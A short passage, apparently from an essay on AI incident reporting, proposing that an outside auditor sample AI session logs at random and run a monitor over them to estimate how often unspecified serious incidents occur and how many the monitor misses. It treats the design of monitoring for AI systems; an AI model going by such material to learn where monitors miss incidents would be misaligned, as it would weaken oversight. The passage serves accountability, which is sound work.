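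Finally, the decision to report an event cannot depend on whether it is embarrassing or already in the newspapers. According to The News International, the Observatory wants AI companies to monitor for serious incidents and disclose them. That would reveal more cases, but if a company publishes only its incidents, readers still don't know how many runs were uneventful. An outside auditor could draw sessions at random from the logs, apply the agreed definition and publish the result every quarter, even when it is zero. Random sampling alone would work better for common breaches than for rare ones. At a rate of 1 in 23,500, a sample of 10,000 sessions would most likely contain no incidents, so the auditor would have to run a monitor over far more of the logs and measure how many incidents it misses.
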